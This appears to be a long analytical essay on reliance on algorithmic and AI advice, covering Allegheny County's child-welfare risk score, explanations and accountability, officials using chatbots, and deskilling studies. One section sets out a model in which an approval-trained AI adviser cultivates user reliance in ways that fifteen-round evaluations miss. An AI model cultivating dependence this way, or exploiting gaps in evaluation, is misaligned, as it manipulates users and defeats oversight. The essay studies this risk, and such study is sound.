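The scale is easy to misread because someone who hears "15 out of 20" may well imagine a greater danger than the score represents. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar score, a child who scored 15 had a 14% chance of removal within two years, and a child who scored 20 had a 48% chance. The screen also displayed this percentage in a corner, but staff appear to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

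Pennsylvania requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as state law defines it. Staff use the score for the remaining reports, which mainly allege neglect. A call screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. At first, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could still overrule it. By April 2024, the county had replaced the number with a label for some families:

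- If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol", and the software selects an investigation by default.
- If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, the screener sees "low-risk protocol", and the default is no investigation.

Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

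### When the number was wrong

After the launch, a fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so staff saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including the months before the launch. Most of the scores staff saw had been right or nearly right.

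Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they began using it, but they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners also seem to have recognised many families whose score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners' concern was often justified.

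Staff were worse at overruling false alarms. When the screen wrongly showed a mandatory screen-in, they investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all families with that label. Overruling the label required a supervisor's approval, and screeners may fear missing a child in danger more than ordering an unnecessary visit.

Screeners were probably able to protect the underrated families because they had information of their own. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, where the correct figures remained. Many had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test this explanation because they were studying past decisions, and they wonder whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well.

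The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also had expertise, yet biased models misled them. One difference is that the clinicians judged the same X-ray as the model, whereas the child-welfare screeners had evidence that a database fault could not alter, such as a caller's description of an empty kitchen.

The screen gave no reasons for the score, and it is unclear whether reasons would have helped. A list of inputs might have shown a screener that the program had counted none of a family's earlier reports. But she might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. Similarly, hospital staff in the shift-planning study spent less time looking at the plan when suggestions came with explanations.

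### How staff guessed at the reasons

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, visited the hotline to see how people used the score. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, 7 of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched the supervisors make 14 decisions.

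Most of these people knew very little about how the tool worked, although some had used it for years. One screener compared using it to religious faith. The county had published detailed documentation online, but it deliberately told its own staff little because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

The staff therefore experimented with the tool. They bet on what a family's score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected the score. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, which made the tool seem unreliable.

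They often guessed correctly, for example that earlier reports and younger children raised the score. But they believed that a larger family always meant a higher score, when in the model having more children lowered it. Some thought the current allegation made little difference, although the model had included its general type since 2018.

Such mistakes matter because staff used their guesses to correct the score. Suppose a screener sees a score of 17 for a family with five children and discounts it because she thinks the number of children has inflated it. That number actually lowered the score, so something else in the file must have raised it, and she has corrected it in the wrong direction.

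Staff made more convincing corrections when they knew something specific about a family. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score without showing that the child is in danger. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff ordered an investigation because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative.

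Staff did not always reject a score they recognised as bad. An internal team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins, and some staff said they had followed the score against their own judgment. Each override also required a written explanation, which staff found tedious and thought nobody used. Withholding information about the score from staff did not prevent manipulation. One person held back when entering allegations that might raise the score unfairly.

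The study had only 13 participants, so it cannot show how common any of this was. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted that staff understood little about how the tool calculates its scores. The department promised to train them in the science behind the tool and to give them feedback on when overrides improved or weakened decisions.

### Whether explanations give people power

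Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they wanted to see the main factors behind a score and to test how it would change if a fact were different. Researchers often recommend explanations like these for affected people too. Zeynep Pamuk of the University of Oxford argues in *Beyond Transparency* that such explanations can make people more dependent. Her main concern is the power governments gain over citizens by using algorithms.

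Pamuk begins with counterfactual explanations, which in a tool like the AFST would tell parents what to change in order to keep their child. The tool might tell a mother to keep appointments, stop drinking, get mental health treatment or move to a new home. If the advice is correct, it gives her the power to keep her child. But she doesn't learn why these changes matter or who chose them from the many possible ones. With her child at stake, she has little choice but to comply, so the state gains power over how she lives. Pamuk calls this "empowering subjection", a phrase she takes from the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, and stresses that it is still subjection.

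Although a human caseworker could make the same demands, Pamuk says that parents can argue with a caseworker, and that a person's demands are more likely to make sense to them. She adds that when people follow an algorithm's recommendations, they make its predictions more accurate, which makes the algorithm harder to reform.

Her reply depends partly on how the agency uses the counterfactual. If an official had to meet the mother and defend each demand, she could argue with them as she would with a caseworker. European law similarly combines explanations, which may include counterfactuals, with a right to contest the decision.

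In the case of the AFST, counterfactuals also seem more useful for accountability than Pamuk thinks. She argues that they do little because they locate the problem in the individual. But many of the tool's inputs are things a parent cannot change, such as her former partner's repeated reports. A parent who is told "Your score would have been 9 if he had not reported you" cannot change what he did, but she learns of a good reason to object to the tool.

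Her argument against full technical disclosure fits the county better. Even if a government published the model's structure and weights, along with how much each input contributed to each decision, most people could not use this material. Somebody would have to select what matters and explain it plainly. Officials often lack the expertise to do this, and the people they hire may come from the firm that built the system. Officials and the public then depend on unelected intermediaries who have their own interests and whom existing rules may not hold to account.

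Allegheny County has been unusually open about its child-welfare score, but its documents did not give its own staff a working knowledge of it. Most of the people who have used the county's data to evaluate the tool are academic researchers, including some who built it.

### How researchers can disagree about fairness

Race is the most disputed question. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool.

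GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that another group, led by Hao-Fei Cheng, found racial disparities in the tool's recommendations, which staff reduced when they disagreed with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at the first 17 months and found that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor increased disparities.

The first two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not, while Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone. Staff with the tool could be fairer than both staff without it and the tool alone. An official deciding whether to keep the tool needs the first comparison, and one considering letting it decide by itself needs the second.

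Even a single study can support different figures for how much a gap narrowed. The reduction of 3.3 points is 30% of the original 11-point gap. But among children with the same risk score, the gap was 6 points and fell by 3.1, which is about half. Both figures are correct, so someone promoting the tool could quote the larger one, and a parent would need an expert to tell her about the other.

### Justifying the whole system

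Pamuk proposes that officials should justify the system as a whole, in public and in terms people can argue about. She distinguishes five things they could justify:

1. the decision in an individual case;
2. the rule or algorithm that produced it;
3. the choice of what the system should optimise;
4. how the developers trained it to do this, and how well it does;
5. its effects on society, including who gains and who loses.

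Counterfactuals and technical disclosure mainly address the first two. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the other three, because these involve political choices that citizens can judge without following the calculation.

The AFST shows why this could help. It predicts removal from home, but its web page describes the result as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. Removal differs from harm because it is a decision by caseworkers and a judge. If they have been quicker to remove children from poor families, the model will learn to predict removal more often for those families. A parent who knows no statistics can understand this objection and ask the county to answer it.

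She can also question the cut-off. If about half of the children with a score of 20 are removed within two years, as with the similar score in *Better Together?*, the families of the other half still face an investigation by default. The public has as much standing as statisticians to decide how many such investigations are worth accepting to protect one child.

The county has given a partial justification for the tool. It says it wants to miss fewer children in danger, carry out fewer unnecessary investigations and make more consistent decisions. It also reports that before the tool was introduced, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. If those risk levels come from the model itself, this evidence is weaker than it seems, because it depends on the model being right.

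Pamuk objects that officials have not publicly defended the trade-offs where the families most affected could hear and question them. The county says it engaged with the community before the launch. But its 2024 review shows how easily officials can treat a political objection as a misunderstanding. In seven discussion groups, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others mostly opposed such tools, and the county wrote that their concerns did not appear justified. Evidence of smaller racial gaps addresses one of those concerns, but not the suggestion that the county should have given the money to families instead.

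Pamuk's most successful example is the formula that set grades in the UK in 2020, after the government cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams, because of the pandemic. The formula did not use machine learning. It relied on each school's past results and its teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. From a counterfactual explanation, they would have learned that they needed to rank higher in their school. Officials instead explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to those of earlier years, so people could connect this choice to the students who had lost out. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

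The example supports her argument, but the students, unlike families in Allegheny, received their grades at the same time and could compare them with one another's and with their teachers' predictions. Much of their anger may therefore have come from the results themselves. A family under investigation in Allegheny is unlikely even to learn its score, because the investigator does not know it. Families would need published results for different groups before they could organise around unfair treatment.

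The main weakness of Pamuk's remedy is that producing those results takes experts. Officials cannot say who gains and who loses without analyses like those of Rittenhouse and Cheng, and the public would again need help to interpret them. A justified system can also be wrong about a particular family. The mother whose file includes a father in jail needs to be able to see and correct that file, even if the county can defend its policy well.

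### How laypeople can judge experts

People depend on experts whenever they take a prescribed drug or cross a bridge. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is often rational, because a layperson who insists on thinking everything through for herself will usually do worse. Experts also depend on one another, as in Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If he is right, depending on intermediaries is a problem only when nobody can check them.

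In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues and answers the other side, how many other experts agree with them, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

In the Allegheny case, the experts' arguments help a layperson a little. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng's comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. A layperson can follow this objection and see that it doesn't settle whether the staff reduced the tool's disparities. The experts' qualifications help less, since both sides have them.

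Agreement is harder to judge. Goldman warned that extra experts add little if they repeat one another. The county's review lists three studies in which such tools narrowed the racial gap in investigations, by 32%, 46% and 50%. The county commissioned the first, and members of the development team co-wrote the second. The third, a randomised trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills in Larimer County, Colorado, looks more independent, but only 4% of the children in that county's child-protection system were Black. Three studies that agree are still better evidence than one, but weaker than three independent studies in Allegheny would have been.

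The developers' stake in the score is a good reason to let another team reanalyse the same records, but it does not prove that they are wrong. They know the data well, and their latest study appeared in an academic journal.

A track record is the most useful evidence for laypeople, because they can see whether a prediction came true without knowing how anyone made it. But the AFST influences its own record. A low score makes an investigation less likely, and a court is unlikely to remove a child whom nobody has investigated, so low scores will tend to look correct. A fairer test would use an outcome that the agency does not decide. Grimon and Mills found that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff had access to the score.

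Independent auditors and competing experts can therefore make it much safer to depend on experts' answers to questions of fact, provided that they have access to the data and do not work for the developer. But they cannot decide how many unnecessary investigations of families the county should accept. Experts may try to settle such questions by choosing a definition of fairness, and that risk is the strongest reason to adopt Pamuk's proposal alongside audits.

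### Officials who take advice from chatbots

Everyone in Allegheny at least knows the tool exists, whereas the public may never find out that a minister has asked a chatbot for advice. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* collects what is known about this in Germany, Switzerland and the UK, and the organisation describes its findings as preliminary.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. He said he asks for two or three more ideas, thinks about them, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts from his official work, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In the UK, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including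 why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for wider lists of prompts as vexatious.

Civil servants use these systems as well. More than 6,000 people used Redbox, a chatbot built for the British government, before officials began replacing it with commercial products in 2025. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants.

AlgorithmWatch also tested how models respond to the kinds of prompts officials might write. In one test, a model drafted replies to two German politicians' offices, both of which asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The reply to the centre-left office said the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to the centre-right office said it favoured caution, both with "medium" confidence. Each office would have received support for what it already believed. AlgorithmWatch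 attributes the difference to the change of politician, but the two emails also expressed different worries about regulation, so the model may have been responding to those.

In another test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university research institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a foundation that campaigns against nuclear power. A human reader might rate it higher from the foundation, since an argument that persuades an opponent could be unusually strong. These were small tests, and similar changes often made no difference. But an official who asks only once cannot tell whether her wording has affected the answer.

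Ministers usually have advisers who could catch such a problem, as the hotline staff caught some of the bad scores. Advisers are a weaker safeguard if they have put similar questions to the same chatbot, because their agreement is no longer independent. The safeguard would weaken further if officials grew more reliant on chatbots with use. AlgorithmWatch wants officials to try several prompts and record how they accepted or challenged the answers. A simple version would be to ask the question again from the opposite political position and file both answers so that a colleague, or later a parliamentary committee, could compare them.

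## How reliance on an adviser can grow

In AI safety research, boxing means giving a system no means of acting and letting it only answer questions. This seems safe because nothing happens until a person acts on an answer, and an official who asks a chatbot for advice can always ignore it. Researchers have long suspected that boxing has a weak point, because the people who read the answers do act on them.

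Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, presents a mathematical model of reliance on an adviser. He argues that people are free to ignore advice in any single exchange, but that safety depends on what happens over many exchanges. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, which are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she can't find the way by herself. Experiments on overreliance mostly test whether people follow wrong advice in one sitting, while Oberman's model describes how the habit of following advice could grow.

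### From one round to the next

In the model, ε (epsilon) is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. At ε = 0 she does what she would have done anyway, and at ε = 1 she always does as the adviser says. After each round, her reliance changes:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how much a message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, and a plain answer may have an η of zero. The formula multiplies η by 1 − ε, the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance rises. δ (delta) is the rate at which reliance fades.

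Suppose η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02 in every round, and the person starts at ε = 0.10. In the first round, she keeps 98% of her old reliance, which is 0.098, and adds a tenth of the remaining 0.90, which is 0.09, for a total of 0.188. The next two rounds bring her reliance to 0.265 and 0.334, and after ten rounds it is about 0.63. It levels off where the gains equal the losses, at η/(η + δ) = 0.1/0.12, or about 0.83.

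With these numbers, reliance fades much more slowly than it grows. If the adviser stopped building her reliance when it reached 0.83, it would take about 34 rounds to fall by half. It had passed that level within five rounds when it was growing. But the numbers are invented, and Oberman does not estimate η or δ for any real chatbot.

### What a reliant person can still secure

Oberman measures a person's power by the value she can guarantee herself, whatever the adviser says:

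W(ε) = the maximum, over her plans, of the minimum, over the adviser's messages, of the value she obtains

The decision-maker chooses the plan that does best against the worst messages the adviser could send. Let W(ε) be the outcome she can guarantee when her reliance on the adviser is ε. Oberman proves that if ε′ is greater than ε, then W(ε′) ≤ W(ε), so relying more on the adviser never increases what she can guarantee, whatever her goals are.

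Oberman's proof needs one condition, which he calls Echo. The adviser must be able to recommend anything the person could have done by herself, including "carry on as you were". An adviser with more influence can then imitate one with less by using its extra influence to recommend what she was going to do anyway, so it can do at least as much harm. Oberman considers the condition realistic for language models, which can produce almost any text.

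Her guarantee falls if the adviser can always send a message that leaves her worse off than anything she would choose herself, but the theorem does not establish that it always falls. In his simplest example, she chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she would always choose the hard task. If the adviser recommends the easy one, she can guarantee only 1 − ε per round on average, which is 0.17 when ε is 0.83.

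An adviser that always recommended the hard task would leave her with the full value of 1, but her guarantee would still be 0.17 because she would have little protection if the recommendations changed. Oberman takes this standard from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody does. The standard may seem too strict, since most people would gladly depend on an excellent doctor. Oberman partly allows for this by giving a helpful adviser credit when he calculates a person's overall loss.

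### When cultivating reliance pays

An adviser needs no wish for power to gain from a user's reliance. Oberman assumes that it earns a reward equal to the user's approval in each round:

approval = q + αε

The first term, q, is approval for what the message says. The second is extra approval from a user who relies on the adviser and so questions its answers less. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or send a "cultivating" message, which is slightly less useful and lowers approval by c but raises ε.

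Cultivation is therefore an investment. It costs c now and adds αη(1 − ε) to approval in every later round, provided that reliance does not fade. Whether this pays depends on how much later rounds count. Oberman gives each round γ (gamma) times the weight of the one before, so a γ close to 1 represents a long relationship. If the relationship has no fixed end, cultivating pays when

γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ) > c

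The left side shrinks as ε rises, so the policy that earns the most approval cultivates reliance early and then stops. As γ approaches 1, the stopping point approaches complete reliance.

In the paper's example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, and the user starts with no reliance. A cultivating message in the first round costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. A session of fifteen rounds has fourteen later rounds, which together are worth

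0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This is less than the cost, so the best policy is never to cultivate. A sixteenth round raises the total to about 0.102, which is more than the cost, so the best policy then includes cultivating. The system and its reward are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who tested only fifteen-round sessions would find nothing wrong.

The figure of sixteen rounds depends on how fast each message builds reliance. If each message built reliance ten times as fast, three rounds would be enough by the same calculation. The result also depends on how developers train the system. If people rate single answers and training rewards nothing else, the model gets no reward for reliance that builds up later. The incentive would be much stronger if a company rewarded its chatbot for keeping users satisfied over months of conversation.

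### Caps and resets

Oberman shows that a company cannot rule out later harm by checking at launch that users follow little of the advice. No message can shift behaviour by more than ε, the current limit on the advice's influence, so every message passes the check even while ε grows.

A cap keeps ε below a fixed limit throughout the relationship. If each round is worth between 0 and 1, the cap limits the guarantee a person can lose to

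cap / (1 − γ)²

With a cap of 0.05 and γ = 0.9, someone who follows one recommendation in twenty could lose up to 5 out of a possible total of 10, or half of what she might have obtained, because one bad decision can spoil all the rounds after it. A cap also can't reverse such a decision. If an adviser recommends the same irreversible step in every round, someone who follows 5% of its advice has a 92% chance of taking that step within 50 rounds. And unless the cap is very tight, the adviser still gains from increasing her reliance up to the cap.

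A memory reset returns ε to a low starting value after a fixed number of rounds. In the example, resetting it to zero every fifteen rounds removes the gain from cultivating. A reset does not limit how much reliance can grow within a session, and it does little for a user who trusts the adviser from the start.

Both measures would be harder to apply in practice. Erasing a chatbot's memory does not remove the user's habit of following its advice. A cap requires somebody to measure reliance and enforce the limit, and Oberman points out that the people enforcing it may use AI themselves. Both measures also reduce the benefits of good advice.

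### Using advice to make a plan of one's own

A person in the model either follows the message or does what she would have done anyway. Oberman leaves out a third response, using the message to form a different plan. A driver who hears "turn left" might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose another route.

This omission matters for explanations, although this is an inference that Oberman does not draw. A driver told only to turn left has little to plan with. If she is also told that an accident has closed the bridge, she can use what she knows about the area and may think of a better detour. A good explanation thus makes possible the response that the model omits. If so, the model best describes people who receive advice without reasons, or with reasons they cannot use.

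In a supplement, Oberman briefly considers a person who uses the messages in her own plans. She can guarantee herself at least as much as someone who does not use them. At ε = 1, however, she always complies and never carries out her own plan, so the two are equally badly off. Whether her guarantee falls steadily as ε rises to 1 is an open question. An explanation can therefore protect her only while she sometimes acts on her own judgment. One that merely makes the advice more convincing could reduce that protection and raise η.

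The model also treats reliance as a single number, although someone may trust a chatbot about recipes but not about medicine. It assumes that reliance grows whether the advice is good or bad, whereas real users may lose trust after a serious mistake. Oberman chose this assumption because he wanted guarantees that hold in the worst case. The sixteen-round result also assumes that reliance does not fade during a session.

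Finally, the model does not include any decline in the person's ability to do the task alone. Oberman acknowledges that skills can decline with disuse, and that neither a cap nor a reset would restore them.

### Whether unaided skill declines

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics switched the software on or off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

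Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% (226 of 795) of the colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived, but in only 22.4% (145 of 648) of those they did without it afterwards. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes or other differences between patients could still explain it.

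*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The result for adenomas per examination is a weak objection. That number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is as large a proportional drop as in the main result, but the measure varies more between patients. Advanced adenomas did not decline at all. They are rare, so the study could easily have missed a change, but it found no sign that doctors overlooked more of the most worrying growths.

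Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to forget a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the software. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the result pointed to a change in behaviour. If the effect is real, it occurred even though the doctors still practised regularly, doing nearly half of their examinations unaided.

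A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. It recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
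|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before. This trial was not randomised either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The two studies do not establish whether AI erodes the skills of experienced doctors, and the Norwegian results are a good reason not to treat the Polish figure as typical.

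Randomised experiments on other tasks give better evidence about causes, but they test only brief use. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved results at first, but once it was removed, the people who had used it did worse than those who had never had it and were more likely to give up. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice software engineers worked with or without AI. Those with access understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors, without saving significant time. As novices, they had missed a chance to learn a skill rather than lost one they already had.

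How people use an AI's help appears to affect how well they do without it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked an AI for help did worse after it was removed, although this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted AI help improved students' maths practice but lowered their later unaided scores. A tutor designed to support the students' own work largely avoided this harm.

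*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the task was to recommend exercises. People did better on their own afterwards if the AI had compared its choice with an alternative than if it had justified only its own choice. A comparison may teach people how to choose, which would also help them with the next case.

Other designs try to make people think about which work they hand over. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who received such feedback scored close to the group without AI on an unaided test. The feedback seems to have prevented most of the loss of skill, but it did not make people better than they would have been without AI.

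### An authority that cannot act without its AI

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes how a whole institution could come to depend on AI. In its hypothetical example, a financial authority first uses AI for routine work, such as detecting fraud, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm. The AI does this well, so staff come to trust it, and managers give it harder tasks because it costs less than people.

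Eventually the authority asks the AI about financial crises. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in detail from the last, so the AI has little relevant data. It may still give confident advice. The leadership may have insisted that the AI only advises. But if the AI presents a choice between a sensible-looking option and a disaster, and nobody can follow its reasoning, officials can do little but accept its advice.

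By then the authority may be unable to switch the system off, because it performs vital functions. Danielsson and Uthemann contrast this with today's flash crashes, sudden market falls that exchanges can stop by halting trading.

This scenario is hypothetical, and the paper does not report that any authority has reached this point. It is plausible partly because reliance can grow even if the AI does not try to encourage it. Staff come to trust the AI because it gives good advice on easy tasks, and then they trust it on tasks where nobody has tested it. A long record of catching fraud, for example, is little evidence that the AI can give good advice during a bank run.

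Danielsson and Uthemann want AI systems to explain their conclusions and state how accurate they are likely to be. They don't think this is enough, so they also advise authorities to consult systems from several vendors, trained on different data. If an authority used the same system as the banks it supervises, it could miss mistakes the system had led the banks to make.

They also suggest testing an AI on hypothetical crises. An authority could run some of those exercises with the AI switched off. It would then find out before a real crisis if its staff could not produce a workable plan.

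### When it is reasonable to defer

According to preemptionism, a view associated with Linda Zagzebski, a person who recognises a reliable authority should replace her own reasons with its verdict instead of weighing the two together. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines whether this view should extend to AI systems that outperform human experts.

The main argument for relying on an adviser is its track record. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a user 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34. The AI will be right on about 27 of those and the user on about 7. If the user can't tell which 7, she does best to follow the AI every time.

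Lange objects that even a reliable AI can lack information the user has, and that the AI's success may lead her to assume it has already considered everything she knows. People can often tell when a human expert hesitates or contradicts himself, but an AI may give no such signs. If the AI also gives no reasons, a user who discards her own reasons is left with a conclusion she doesn't understand.

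He therefore prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output is a strong reason to believe something but does not replace the user's other reasons. She should normally defer, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the AI has been validated;
- there is evidence that it is biased or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
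- she has independent reasons that it plausibly did not consider.

In ordinary cases, the two views lead to the same advice. They differ over whether people can recognise the exceptions. Lange admits that his account is hard to follow in practice, and it is hardest for non-experts. A patient is unlikely to know where developers have validated a chatbot, or whether her odd symptom is a good reason to doubt its answer. A preemptionist could reply that people in the used-car experiment were usually wrong when they overruled the AI, so they should have deferred more.

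Explanations could make Lange's exceptions easier to recognise. To know whether the AI missed something, a user needs to know what it took into account. A list of the facts it used may be enough, even if she can't follow the calculation. The child-welfare screener who noticed that a family's file included a father in jail had this kind of reason to think the AI had missed something.

Lange also argues that weighing the AI's output against one's own reasons keeps people engaged and slows the loss of expertise. A preemptionist could answer that people should practise without putting decisions at risk. A doctor could record her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, follow the AI if it has the better record, and later check who was right. She would keep exercising her judgment and learn in which kinds of cases to trust it over the AI's.

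### Skills that may not be worth keeping

A decline in unaided skill is not always a reason to change anything. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people working with AI are often more capable than before, even if they may be less capable without it. It also contrasts the small amount of research on skill loss with a large body of contrary findings on earlier technologies.

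The case for accepting some loss of unaided skill is strongest when the AI system is always available and has proved itself in tests. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic that always used the software might reasonably accept some decline in how well its doctors perform without it. But a trial under everyday conditions found no benefit from this type of software, and a clinic with the same experience would get nothing in return for that decline.

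The reply is much weaker for skills people need to judge the advice. The American exemption for medical software assumes that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, which she cannot do if she has forgotten how to make the diagnosis herself. A driver who has forgotten the route will at least notice when she arrives at the wrong address, but a financial supervisor who can no longer assess a bank may not discover that the AI was wrong until the bank fails.
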